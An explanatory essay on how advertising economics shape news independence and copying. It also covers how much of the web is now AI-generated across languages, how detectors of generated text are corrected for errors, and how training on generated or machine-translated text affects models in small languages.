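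Small outlets depended on government advertising far more than Clarín did. It made up less than 5% of total advertising at Clarín and La Nación in April 2004, compared with 29% at Página 12. In the far southern province of Tierra del Fuego, government agencies supplied about 75% of the average outlet's advertising income. In December 2002, the newspaper Río Negro reported on a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising that month. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in the newspaper's favor in September 2007, nearly five years later.

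Private advertisers may also depend on the government. In 2005 an Argentine official said the magazine Noticias, which was critical of Kirchner, would get no government advertising because of a "political decision". After the magazine sued, its private advertising fell by half, according to its editor, although its circulation was growing. Banks and utilities need the goodwill of their regulators, and in a small economy these companies can account for much of the advertising market.

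### Media capture in Iraqi Kurdistan

Media capture is the control of news media by a government or by business interests connected to politicians. Faris, Maeseele and Smets (2023), in *The Impact of Advertisers on Media and Journalism in Transitional Democracies*, studied it in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, where two parties have long dominated politics. They interviewed 19 journalists, editors, managers and media regulators in the summer of 2019.

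Besides influence over coverage, some advertisers wanted state money or personal gain, and some advertised in outlets close to powerful politicians to get closer to those politicians. Badly paid journalists, in turn, built informal networks with advertisers. Faris and colleagues describe something similar in earlier research on Latin America, where some journalists lived off the advertisements they sold. Officials there threatened journalists who didn't write positive reports, and journalists threatened to ruin officials who gave them no advertising.

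Interviews with 19 people can't establish how common this is, and the researchers couldn't get access to the advertisers. The decline of the region's two best-known independent newspapers, Hawlati and Awene, is better documented. Both depended on sales, advertising and international aid. After an economic crisis began in 2014, Hawlati's circulation fell from 6,000 to 2,000 and Awene's from 13,000 to 4,000. Hawlati closed from February 2016 to April 2018, and Awene later gave up its printed edition. Outlets funded by parties and politicians did not depend on advertising in the same way.

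A collapse in advertising can therefore damage independent journalism even if no newspaper trades favorable coverage for money, because independent papers close while captured ones survive. The Argentine study would miss this effect because it examines only outlets still in business.

### How much French outlets copied, and who got the readers

For *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017), Cagé, Hervé and Viaud gathered about 2.5 million documents, made up of the text that 86 French news outlets put online in 2013 and French-language dispatches from the news agency Reuters. One program grouped articles with similar vocabulary and dates into 25,215 news events. Another went through each event in order of publication and marked as copied any passage of at least 100 characters that had appeared in an earlier article.

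In half of the events, a second outlet published within 22 minutes of the first, and in a quarter within about four minutes. Some outlets automatically posted dispatches from Agence France-Presse, the national news agency.

Only 32.6% of the text about these events was original. Most of the copying was legitimate, because outlets pay news agencies for the right to reprint their dispatches. Excluding agency text, the average article took about 16% of its content from competitors, and only 3.4% of articles named the competitor they had copied.

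To estimate how much the original reporter lost to copying, the researchers needed to know how many people read each article, but they had only daily totals for each site. They divided these totals among the articles according to how often people shared each one on Facebook or Twitter, and checked the approach against five months of reader data from the newspaper Le Monde. By this estimate, original text made up a third of what outlets published but 45% to 61% of what people read. Outlets that copied less had larger audiences, and within one outlet the more original articles did better. An article with 50 percentage points more original text than another on the same event got about 40% more Facebook shares.

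Cagé and colleagues use these figures as a rough guide to the share of the audience that the original reporter keeps. The guide is rough because a paragraph that a copying outlet added itself also counts as original. The figures also include agency text that outlets had paid for. Without it, original text was 69% of what outlets published and 80% to 84% of what people read. This suggests that word-for-word copying by competitors took about a fifth of the audience for French news in 2013, which an outlet can probably survive.

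The study's program couldn't recognize rewritten stories, so the true loss was larger. Two-thirds of the documents belonged to no event, and most of those came from local newspapers covering matters that nobody else reported. Only 7% of the events began with an outlet's own exclusive reporting, and 1.3% with an investigation. Most of the rest came from public sources such as government announcements and sports results, which gave no outlet an exclusive to copy.

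### Why readers left the copy, and 15,000 French sites later

Cagé and colleagues explain their result with a small model. Suppose your favorite newspaper has copied a story from a rival. If you stay, you get some fixed pleasure *u* from reading your favorite paper, plus *λv*, where *v* is how much you value the original story and *λ* is the quality of the copy, between 0 and 1. If you switch to the rival, you get *v*. When *v* is spread evenly across readers from zero to twice its average, the share of readers who switch is

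1 − *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *λ*) × average *v*)

In an invented case where *u* is 0.4 times the average *v*, 60% of readers switch to the original if the copy is half as good. A third switch if the copy is 70% as good, and none do if it is 80% as good. Originality is therefore well protected when copies are poor, but the protection can disappear quickly as they improve. French copies in 2013 were poor. Outlets that copied an article usually reproduced only part of it, and the researchers believe they rarely took the pictures and charts.

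Language models make better copies of news articles. In early 2024, the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began receiving Google Alerts from news sites he had never heard of, and found that their reporters did not exist. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that his list has grown to more than 15,000 French-language sites. They published translated articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or generated paraphrases of French journalists' work. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, an average of at least 25 each.

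Manach's list for French alone is four times as long as NewsGuard's count of AI content farms in 16 languages. The two probably use different definitions, and Manach has searched intensively in one language. A repeat of the 2013 study would miss most of this copying. A paraphrase shares no passages of 100 characters with its source, so the program would score it as original, and French news would appear to have become more original.

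The model assumes that readers see both versions of a story and choose between them. A site that appeared last month has no loyal readers, so *u* is zero and everybody should prefer the original. But Manach's sites try to rank in AI search and in Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on many phones. Someone scrolling through the feed sees whichever version Google has picked and has no reason to suspect that there is another. The share of the audience that the original reporter keeps then depends on how well Google tells the two versions apart.

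### When human and AI creators share a platform

Economists have begun to model this kind of competition directly. In Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, each creator on a platform can make something by hand, generate something or leave. Handmade work costs *c* and is about the subject the creator knows. Generated work is free, but its subject is a random draw from whatever the AI model tends to produce. An item earns its creator

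(1 − *γ*) × (*p* ÷ *q*)^*α*

where *p* is the number of people interested in the subject, *q* is the number of items about it, *γ* is the platform's share and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. With *α* at one half, a subject with four times as many items for the same readers pays half as much per item.

If the platform does nothing, most creators end up using AI. Some subjects fill up with generated items and others get too few, and people use the platform less as a result. A creator keeps working by hand only if

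handmade revenue − *c* > generated revenue

Chaimanowong's model has no countries in it, but it is easy to add an advertising rate, *r*, that multiplies all revenue. The condition then becomes

handmade revenue − generated revenue > *c* ÷ *r*

AsterioBid's figures suggest that advertisers pay an eighth as much in Indonesia as in the United States. If *c* were the same in both countries, which it usually isn't, the handmade item would need an advantage eight times as large in Indonesia to be worth making.

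Chaimanowong proposes that the platform share some of its revenue with creators, based on each item's topic and what else is on offer. This encourages people to make valuable content by hand, without the platform needing a tool to detect generated content. In the model, it raises the platform's profit. Chaimanowong also reviews another recent model, in which Luo, Manzoor and Yang found that compensation left creators better off but the platform earned most without it, so companies may not share revenue voluntarily.

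The scheme also fits news badly. In the model, AI produces generic material and leaves neglected subjects alone, but Manach's operators wait for a journalist to report something and then paraphrase it. A payment for writing about a neglected subject would therefore go to both the reporter and the paraphraser.

### Low wages, foreign platforms and the state

Reporters in poorer countries earn much less, so a reported article can cost less than $150 there. If an Indonesian article costs an eighth as much, about $19, it needs about 29,000 views with five advertisements at Indonesian rates, the same as a $150 article with American readers. Whether a newsroom can support itself depends on how advertising rates compare with wages, so low rates alone don't rule it out. Some costs, such as cameras, software and flights, don't fall with wages, and a generated article costs about 5 cents wherever the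 operator lives.

The larger problem with applying Petrova's result today is that advertisers no longer depend on newspapers. A shop that wanted to reach people in an American town in the 1880s had to buy space in a local paper or put up posters. Now it can reach them through Facebook or any website they visit. Social media competes with newspapers far more strongly than handbills did, so Indonesia's advertising market could double without its newsrooms earning much more. The Massachusetts rules show that newspaper rates fell when competition from other ways of advertising grew and rose when it weakened, and that papers' independence rose and fell with those rates.

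A critical outlet that sells online advertising space to foreign companies through automated auctions has an income that officials can't easily cut off, even if it is small. The governor of Neuquén could cancel the province's advertisements in Río Negro, but he couldn't have stopped the bidding in Google's auction. The American papers Petrova studied had no comparable income, since their advertisers were probably mostly local.

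Good evidence from Argentina's provinces and Kurdistan supports the claim that governments fund news outlets where private advertising is scarce. This requires a government with money to spend and a reason to spend it. In Ukraine, foreign donors provided much of the missing money instead.

More advertising might reduce media independence in some places. In one theory that Petrova discusses, a profitable television station is more tempting for a government to seize. In another, sponsors pay more as an outlet's audience grows, provided readers don't much mind slanted news. Petrova compares American institutions of the 1880s with those of Russia or Mexico in the 2000s and suggests extending the results to developing countries only "with caution".

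### Reputation, subscriptions and cheaper reporting

The best evidence that a good reputation protects original reporters comes from France. Outlets there that copied little and were copied a lot averaged about 581,000 visitors a day, compared with 130,000 for outlets that copied a lot and were never copied. Good reporting may have attracted the readers, or big outlets may have been able to afford more reporters.

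Reputation matters most to readers who choose a news site by name. Most readers who arrive through a search engine or social media can't remember which site they were on, according to a 2017 survey that Cagé and colleagues cite. Smaller publishers and those in emerging markets get more of their readers through search and social media, and a good reputation did little to help Myanmar's newsrooms on Facebook. A site's name can also pass to a new owner, as Space Daily's did.

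Subscriptions would solve more of the problem. In 2013, the French site Mediapart charged its readers, hardly copied anyone and had broken some of the country's biggest political scandals. At Indonesian advertising rates, a reader who pays $1 a month brings in as much as about 1,500 page views with five advertisements each, so 2,000 such readers would earn a newsroom as much as three million page views. Subscribers can also punish a newspaper for burying a story, as buyers of Clarín apparently did. But even in rich countries only a minority of online readers pay for news, and $1 is a larger share of an Indonesian's income. A paywall also doesn't stop copying, since one operator with a subscription can paraphrase the story for everyone else.

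Grants can replace advertising for a while, but a foreign government can end them in a month, as the United States did in Ukraine. Hawlati and Awene also received aid, but it didn't keep them going.

Newsrooms can also use AI to transcribe interviews, translate documents and draft routine stories in much less time. If this cut the cost of an Indonesian article from $19 to $10, the article would need about 15,000 views to break even instead of 29,000, which might keep some newsrooms from closing. But the same tools also help paraphrasers, who already had lower costs and would now have more articles to paraphrase.

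Investigations may gain the most from language models. A model can read thousands of pages of company records or public contracts, which used to take a small newsroom months, and a newspaper that publishes the documents with its story offers something a paraphrase lacks. But someone still has to get the records, call the people named in them and pay a lawyer if one of them sues. Models don't make any of that much cheaper, and it is the work that officials who control an advertising budget have most reason to discourage.

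## How much of the crawled web is generated, and in which languages

A list of content farms, even one as long as Manach's, can't show what share of the web is generated, because it includes only sites that somebody went looking for. Estimating the share requires a sample of ordinary web pages and a way to tell which ones a model wrote. Researchers often sample from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that saves billions of public web pages roughly once a month. AI companies also get much of their training text from it.

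Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024. The estimate includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished, so much of the 24% may not come from content farms.

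### Choosing the pages

Common Crawl holds far more pages from obscure sites than from famous ones, so a simple random sample would include relatively few pages from famous ones. The researchers therefore ranked domains by PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search engine. A domain's PageRank is the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there.

They split the ranking into six tiers and drew up to 20,000 domains from each snapshot, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier. They picked pages at random within each domain and weighted each tier's results by its number of pages. The top tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, the European Union and the Financial Times. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of domains, including the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a financial planner in Argentina.

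The study leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text (about 80 English words), which removes 42% of what Common Crawl saved. The crawler also can't reach pages behind a login, inside an app or on sites that block it. Facebook posts like BeeUp's are therefore mostly missing, though the websites that such posts link to may be included. The figures don't measure readership, so a slideshow that nobody opened counts as much as a newspaper's front page.

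### Correcting for the detectors' mistakes

The main detector was Open Pangram, a free model from Pangram Labs, whose software NewsGuard also uses. It misses some generated pages and wrongly flags some human-written ones, at rates that depend heavily on the language. The table applies error rates from the study to three invented samples, each with 1,000 pages, 250 of them generated.

| | English only | No English | Bilingual |
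|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pages the detector catches | 72%, or 180 | 36%, or 90 | 72%, or 180 |
| Human pages it flags by mistake | 4.5%, or 34 | 1%, or 8 | 28.5%, or 214 |
| Total flagged | 214 | 98 | 394 |

The true share is 25% in every column, but anyone who simply counted flags would report 21%, 10% and 39%. If the error rates are known, a short formula recovers the true share:

generated share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

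For the English-only pages, this gives (21.4 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or 25%.

The false-alarm rates for English-only and bilingual pages come from 30 Common Crawl snapshots taken before 2022, when very little of the web was generated, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. To check this, the researchers ran Pangram 4, the company's stronger commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither among the 1,593. Many of the mistakes came from the same sites, so page templates may have set off Open Pangram more than the writing did. The 1% rate for pages without English is the rate the researchers aimed for when they set the detector's threshold.

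Catch rates are harder to establish because measuring them requires texts that a model is known to have written. The 72% comes from one English test collection, and results on others ranged from 66% to 100%. The 36% comes from one multilingual collection of texts written by 2023-era models. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts, so the low figure reflects the free detector's weakness outside English.

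The full calculation applies the same reasoning to many small groups of pages, sorted by language, length, tier and type of domain, and estimates the error rates along with the shares. It also lets the error rates change once, after 2021, because newer models write differently from those in the test collections. A version without that change gave an overall share of 27.7% but fit the data much worse.

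The 24% depends on the assumption of a single change. Every snapshot since 2022 may contain generated text, so a rise in flags could come from more generated pages or from more false alarms. In a trial on a small part of the data, the researchers let the false-alarm rate drift continuously. The share at the end of the series then came out between 9% and 22%, depending on the settings, and the data couldn't show which version was right. However, false alarms could explain most of the increase only if human writing had changed a great deal in a few years.

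The study also relies more on one detector, Open Pangram, than its design suggests. The researchers ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to language models, but it did little better than chance on real web pages. In recent snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

This kind of correction works for averages but can't show whether a particular page was wrongly flagged. In the invented English sample, people wrote 34 of the 214 flagged pages, or about one in six. In the bilingual sample, they wrote more than half of the flagged pages. Common Crawl's language labels can pick up menus and footers, so a Hindi newspaper with English menus may count as bilingual. A company that built a block list with the free detector could wrongly exclude many such sites. Pangram 4 would make far fewer of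 these mistakes, but even a good detector may not settle a dispute. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

### Where the generated pages are

| Group of pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
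|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| Bilingual (English and another language) | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Least central tier of sites | 27.5% |
| Most central tier of sites | 11.6% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The two least central tiers accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021, only a little more than their share of the pages, which is about 70%.

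New content farms start in the lowest tiers because hardly anyone links to them. So do the websites of dog walkers and hair salons, whose owners may use a chatbot to describe their services but aren't trying to earn advertising revenue. The study doesn't record which pages carry advertisements, so it can't distinguish these sites from content farms. An operator that buys an old newsroom's name, as Brown Brothers Media did with Space Daily, also gets its links, so its generated articles would probably appear in a higher tier.

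### Why other estimates are so different

Three other projects have measured generated text on English-language sites, with results ranging from 10% to 50%. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) examined 55,400 English articles from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025.

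| Study | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

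Estimates differ largely because they count different pages. A snapshot of the web includes many pages written before ChatGPT existed. Pew's figure rises from 10% to 35% when it counts only pages dated after November 2022. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and those pages may not be typical. Graphite counted only dated articles and listicles whose code labels them as articles, which leaves out most business pages and probably overrepresents publishers who seek search traffic.

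Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% are the hardest figures to reconcile, because both studies used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from the same summer. The gap is partly due to Visokay and colleagues leaving out pages with little text. Across all languages, 58% of captures have enough text. If the same share holds for English, 33% of those pages is about 19% of all English captures. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's figure, but the whole range lies above it.

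Pew Research Center also seems to have used stricter settings, which miss more generated text. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in Visokay and colleagues' sample. Pew chose its threshold to match Pangram's commercial detector and didn't correct for missed pages, so its 10% estimate is probably too low. Pew also has some evidence of the trend that doesn't depend on a detector. Em dashes, which chatbots use heavily, were about twice as frequent on English pages in January 2026 as three years earlier.

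Graphite differs from Visokay and colleagues on the trend as well as the level. It found that the generated share of new articles reached about 50% in early 2025 and then stayed there. The generated share of all pages can still rise for a while after that. For example, if an archive starts with 1,000 human-written pages, 200 new pages replace 200 old ones every year, and half the new pages are generated, the first year adds 100 generated pages. Once 200 of the 1,000 are generated, about 40 of the pages that drop out each year are generated too, so the net gain falls to 60.

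Growth should therefore have slowed, but on English-only pages it sped up from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. Generated text may have spread to shop pages and company sites, which Graphite doesn't count, or owners may have used models to rewrite their old pages. Visokay and colleagues' assumption about error rates could also be wrong.

Graphite, a marketing agency that helps clients win search traffic, thinks the plateau happened because publishers learned that generated articles do badly in search. This conclusion suits its business, though it may still be true. Brown Brothers Media's generated articles are a clear exception to the pattern, since they often topped Google News.

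### What the language gap means

English-only pages were almost twice as likely to contain AI text as pages without English. The gap hardly changed when Visokay and colleagues compared pages of the same length, tier and type of domain. Across all versions of the calculation that fit the data reasonably well, the share of pages with AI text stayed between 32% and 34% for English-only pages and ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% for pages without English. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the English-only share was higher in every one of those versions.

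One explanation is that publishers generate pages in English to reach American readers, for whom advertisers pay much more. A simpler explanation is that the first good models were best at English, and many of their early users wrote in it.

If English merely had a head start, the gap should close as models improve in other languages. So far it has widened, from 0.6 points in February 2023 to 6.5 in January 2025 and 15.8 in August 2026. This is only weak evidence against a head start, because a technology can take years to spread even after it works well. In August 2026, pages without English were about where English-only pages had been in early 2025, so they may simply be a year and a half behind.

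More specifically, the advertising explanation predicts that the generated share should be much higher in German and Japanese than in Hindi and Indonesian. Visokay and colleagues can't test this, because they put every language except English into one group. BeeUp's websites in Swedish and Dutch would raise that group's average, while honest newspapers in small languages might lower it. English doesn't reliably indicate high advertising rates either, since many English pages are by and for people in India or Nigeria.

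Even a perfect match with advertising rates wouldn't prove that advertisements were the cause, because a customer in a rich country is also worth more to a hair salon or an online shop, so those businesses gain more from an extra page. Common Crawl keeps each page's code, so a researcher could search it for advertising software, much as ProPublica's scraper did on live pages. If the language gap were much larger among pages that sell advertising, the advertising explanation would be far stronger.

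American newspapers show the opposite pattern. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) found AI text in 8% of recent English articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Translation software alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the detector's AI scores fell by an average of 13% when the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. They suggest that local bilingual outlets rely more on translation and other automation. A newsroom with few staff and a small audience has the most to save by using a model, and that should apply in Jakarta or Nairobi as well. Low income may therefore lead publishers who serve their own community to use more AI text, while high advertising rates attract operators who can choose their audience to publish it in English.

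### Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Bengali

Nobody seems to have published the share of generated web pages in any of these four languages. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on collections in English and eight other languages, including Indonesian and Urdu but not Hindi, Swahili, Bengali or Vietnamese. In their sample, 55.5% of non-English pages are in languages that the test collections don't cover. If the detector is worse at those languages than at German or Russian, the true share of generated pages in them is higher than the average suggests.

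Of the four languages, Indonesian would be the easiest to estimate because researchers have test texts for it. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their sampled pages with the detector's scores, so someone could make the estimate without collecting new data.

Hindi has several million fewer texts for testing detectors of generated writing than English does. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) lists 22 earlier collections of such texts, nine of them only in English. The largest English collection has 6.2 million texts, while the Urdu collection has 1,014. The paper's own collection adds about a million Hindi texts, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and essays.

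They also propose a detector that needs little training data in the language. A language model translates a Hindi text into English and back again, and a program compares the result with the original. Generated text tends to come back nearly unchanged, because it was already in the style that models produce, while human text changes more. The method beat the other detectors the researchers tried on Hindi and also worked in Urdu and Arabic, although its accuracy depended on which model did the translating. It could be used to measure how much of the Hindi web is generated, which has not yet been done.

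Much machine-made text in Swahili doesn't come from chatbots. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, looked up the same 150 concepts in 20 language editions of Wikipedia. The Swahili edition had usable articles for only 106 of them, and bots or Wikipedia's translation tool had produced 41.5% of those articles, compared with 15% for Hindi and 13% for Vietnamese. Some of these articles may be good, since volunteers can correct them. But a detector trained to recognize chatbot prose might miss such articles, and Visokay and colleagues would treat any flags on versions from before 2022 as false alarms. A low share of AI text in a small language therefore wouldn't mean that people had written nearly everything else.

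## What generated text does to models trained on it, especially in small languages

AI companies train models on web crawls, so generated pages end up in the training data of later models. The loss of quality or variety that can follow is called model collapse. Its severity depends largely on whether generated text replaces human text in the training data or is added to it.

### Errors that add up and errors that level off

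Suppose a very simple model estimates the average height of adults in a country from measurements of 100 people. If heights typically vary by 7 cm, its estimate will typically be off by 0.7 cm. The model then generates 100 heights, and a second model learns only from those. The second model's estimate includes the first one's error plus a new one of about the same size. As this repeats, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but by the 100th model the typical error is 7 cm. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proved in 2023 that the error in such a chain grows without limit.

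If each model instead learns from the original measurements plus the output of every earlier model, the 100th model's typical error is about 0.9 cm, hardly worse than the first model's.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. If the model has *T* examples and the random noise in them has variance *σ*², the first model's squared error is

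*E* = *σ*² × *d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1)

If each model's output replaces the old data, the *n*th model's error is *n* × *E*, where *E* is the first model's error. If the output is added to the old data, the error is *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds 1.645 × *E*. The terms shrink because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives, so its new random error is scaled by 1/*i*, or 1/*i*² once squared.

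| Training data | Error of 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all later output | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Human data only, growing amount | 1 | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |

Growing a training pool a hundredfold with generated data leaves the model slightly worse than it started, because generated data carries no new information about the truth. The same growth in human data would cut the error to about a hundredth of its original size. Avoiding collapse in this sense only means that the error stops growing. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which accumulated generated data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

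Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The study treated these stories as real data, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated them. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories, and by the eighth round one wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant". When each model's stories were added to the earlier ones, later models did as well as the first or better. But image models' error still rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

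### How realistic the alarming cases are

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, retraining it repeatedly on its own output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the model's error rose at first, then settled between 12.5% and 50% above its starting level, so the model got significantly worse but did not become useless.

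Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two groups disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In the graph, an image model's error doubled within five rounds and then stopped rising. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other did not because the error had stopped rising.

Their main objection is that the most alarming results assume generated text replaces the earlier training data. In practice, developers keep existing data and have used more each time, from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The researchers conclude that a catastrophic loss of performance is unlikely. They expect models to lose some rare material, but don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation proof, so the two papers are not independent.

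The assumption that models train on all the accumulated data is also unrealistic, since developers train on a selection of it. Schaeffer and colleagues say that errors seem to stabilize when models train on a sample of the growing pool, but nobody had proved this when they wrote.

### A million pages in a small language

Adding a million generated pages to 100 million human-written ones makes the pool 1% generated, but adding them to half a million makes it 67% generated. The pools for real languages differ in size by much more than that. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) lists the sizes of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of filtered web text. The table adds a hypothetical million pages of 500 words each to the text in five of the languages.

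| Language | Words in the collection | Share of the total that the new pages would make up |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 trillion | 0.003% |
| Indonesian | 60 billion | 0.8% |
| Urdu | 2.7 billion | 15% |
| Swahili | 570 million | 47% |
| Zulu | 72 million | 87% |

Low advertising rates and scarce text don't always go together. Publishers earn very little from Indonesian readers, but the collection has more Indonesian text than Swedish. A million pages is plausible, since operators in Vietnam published 931,000 Dutch-language posts in two years, although posts are usually shorter than pages.

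In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that model collapse will reach small languages first. They reason that the amount of human text online depends on money and internet access, while almost anyone can use a chatbot. Generated text should therefore track population more closely than human text does, and make up a larger share of the text in poorer communities.

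The argument is plausible, but Jarvis and colleagues don't measure generated shares by language. The best web-wide estimate suggests the opposite, with AI text on a smaller share of pages without English than of English-only pages, though it has no separate figures for Swahili or Zulu. Advertising also draws operators toward languages whose readers are worth more to advertisers, as BeeUp's choice of countries suggests.

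A linear model by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues gives a theoretical estimate of how much more data training takes when some of it is synthetic. If all the data is real, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 means going from 1,000 examples to 10,000. If a tenth is synthetic, it takes 100,000. Needing ten times as much data would hurt a language with few paid writers much more than English. But the result depends on the assumed quality of the synthetic data, and nobody has checked the figure against a real low-resource language.

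Jarvis and colleagues ran one small experiment with GPT-2, an old model trained mostly on English. GPT-2 found Indonesian and Albanian sentences harder to predict than English and French ones, and the distributions of prediction difficulty moved together when they mixed in generated sentences. Swedish and Polish shifted most, although neither is among the smallest languages. The paper's text and caption give different numbers of sentences. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it is better evidence of GPT-2's unfamiliarity with other languages than of collapse.

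Schaeffer and colleagues showed that in a simple model of repeated resampling, the time until only one word is left grows in proportion to the amount of data. With all the world's public text, that would take trillions of generations. Jarvis and colleagues also object to this calculation, because many languages have far less text. This is true, but with Zulu's 72 million words it would still take tens of millions of generations.

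Rare words are a more serious concern. A word that occurs once in ten million appears about seven times in the Zulu collection and 57 times in the Swahili one. If each generation's text were a random resampling of the last, the Zulu word would have roughly a 30% chance of disappearing within ten generations, and the Swahili word less than a 0.01% chance. This again assumes that each generation's text replaces the last. If the old text stays in the pool, the word survives but makes up a smaller share of the training text.

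### Machine translation came first

Small languages had a lot of machine-made text before chatbots. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched 6.4 billion unique sentences with their translations across 90 languages, using Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020.

Sentences that existed in more languages tended to be worse translations. On an automatic quality score, sentence pairs that existed in only two languages averaged 74.5, while those in eight or more averaged 68.3. This suggests that machines did the translating, since few people pay translators to put a web page into eight languages. In the ten languages with the least data, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most.

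Linguists classed 40.1% of English sentences that appeared in eight or more languages as conversation and opinion, compared with 22.5% of those with one translation. The researchers searched for 100 of the sentences that appeared in eight or more languages and found that most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They think people wrote the articles in English and then translated them to earn advertising money.

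Advertising rates make this believable. With five advertisements at Indonesian rates, ten views of a page earn about two-thirds of a cent, which would never pay a translator but is enough when the translation software is free. Still, the researchers inferred the motive from the content and didn't check the pages for advertisements. Some of the translations surely came from ordinary businesses, because the makers of another translation collection told the researchers that removing the output of common translation plug-ins eliminated most of that collection's data in small languages.

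Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages. But they could calculate the share of sentences with a translation for only the 54 largest of the 90 languages. Common Crawl also follows links between versions of a page, so it may find translations more easily than other text.

Wikipedia has the same problem, even though it carries no advertising. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions.

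Small languages may have few people available to correct generated text. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to its Wikipedia in 20 years. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* records the decision to close it, partly because its machine-generated articles were often nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

Errors in a small Wikipedia can have a disproportionate effect on models, because developers often repeat Wikipedia several times in the training data as a source of good text. A translation program trained on bad Greenlandic produces more of it, and someone may then paste the result into another article.

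Translation can also remove correct forms. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes experiments in which translation systems favored the French masculine *président* over the feminine *présidente*. After the systems were repeatedly trained on their own output, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared.

### Translating on purpose

Some researchers see machine translation as a remedy for scarce text. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million English documents that a quality filter had rated highly into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. The Maltese portion is 182 times the size of the largest comparable collection of native web pages. If a developer combined the two, 99.5% of the Maltese text would be translated.

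Researchers trained models of about two billion parameters on either translated or native text. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the translated-text models needed 72% fewer tokens to match the native-text models (28 billion instead of 100 billion). With 100 billion tokens each, the translated-text models scored about 15% higher.

The gain may come entirely from better documents rather than from translation, because the English source had passed a stricter filter than the native text. Many of the tests were also translated from English, which favors a model trained on such translations. Each model was trained only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

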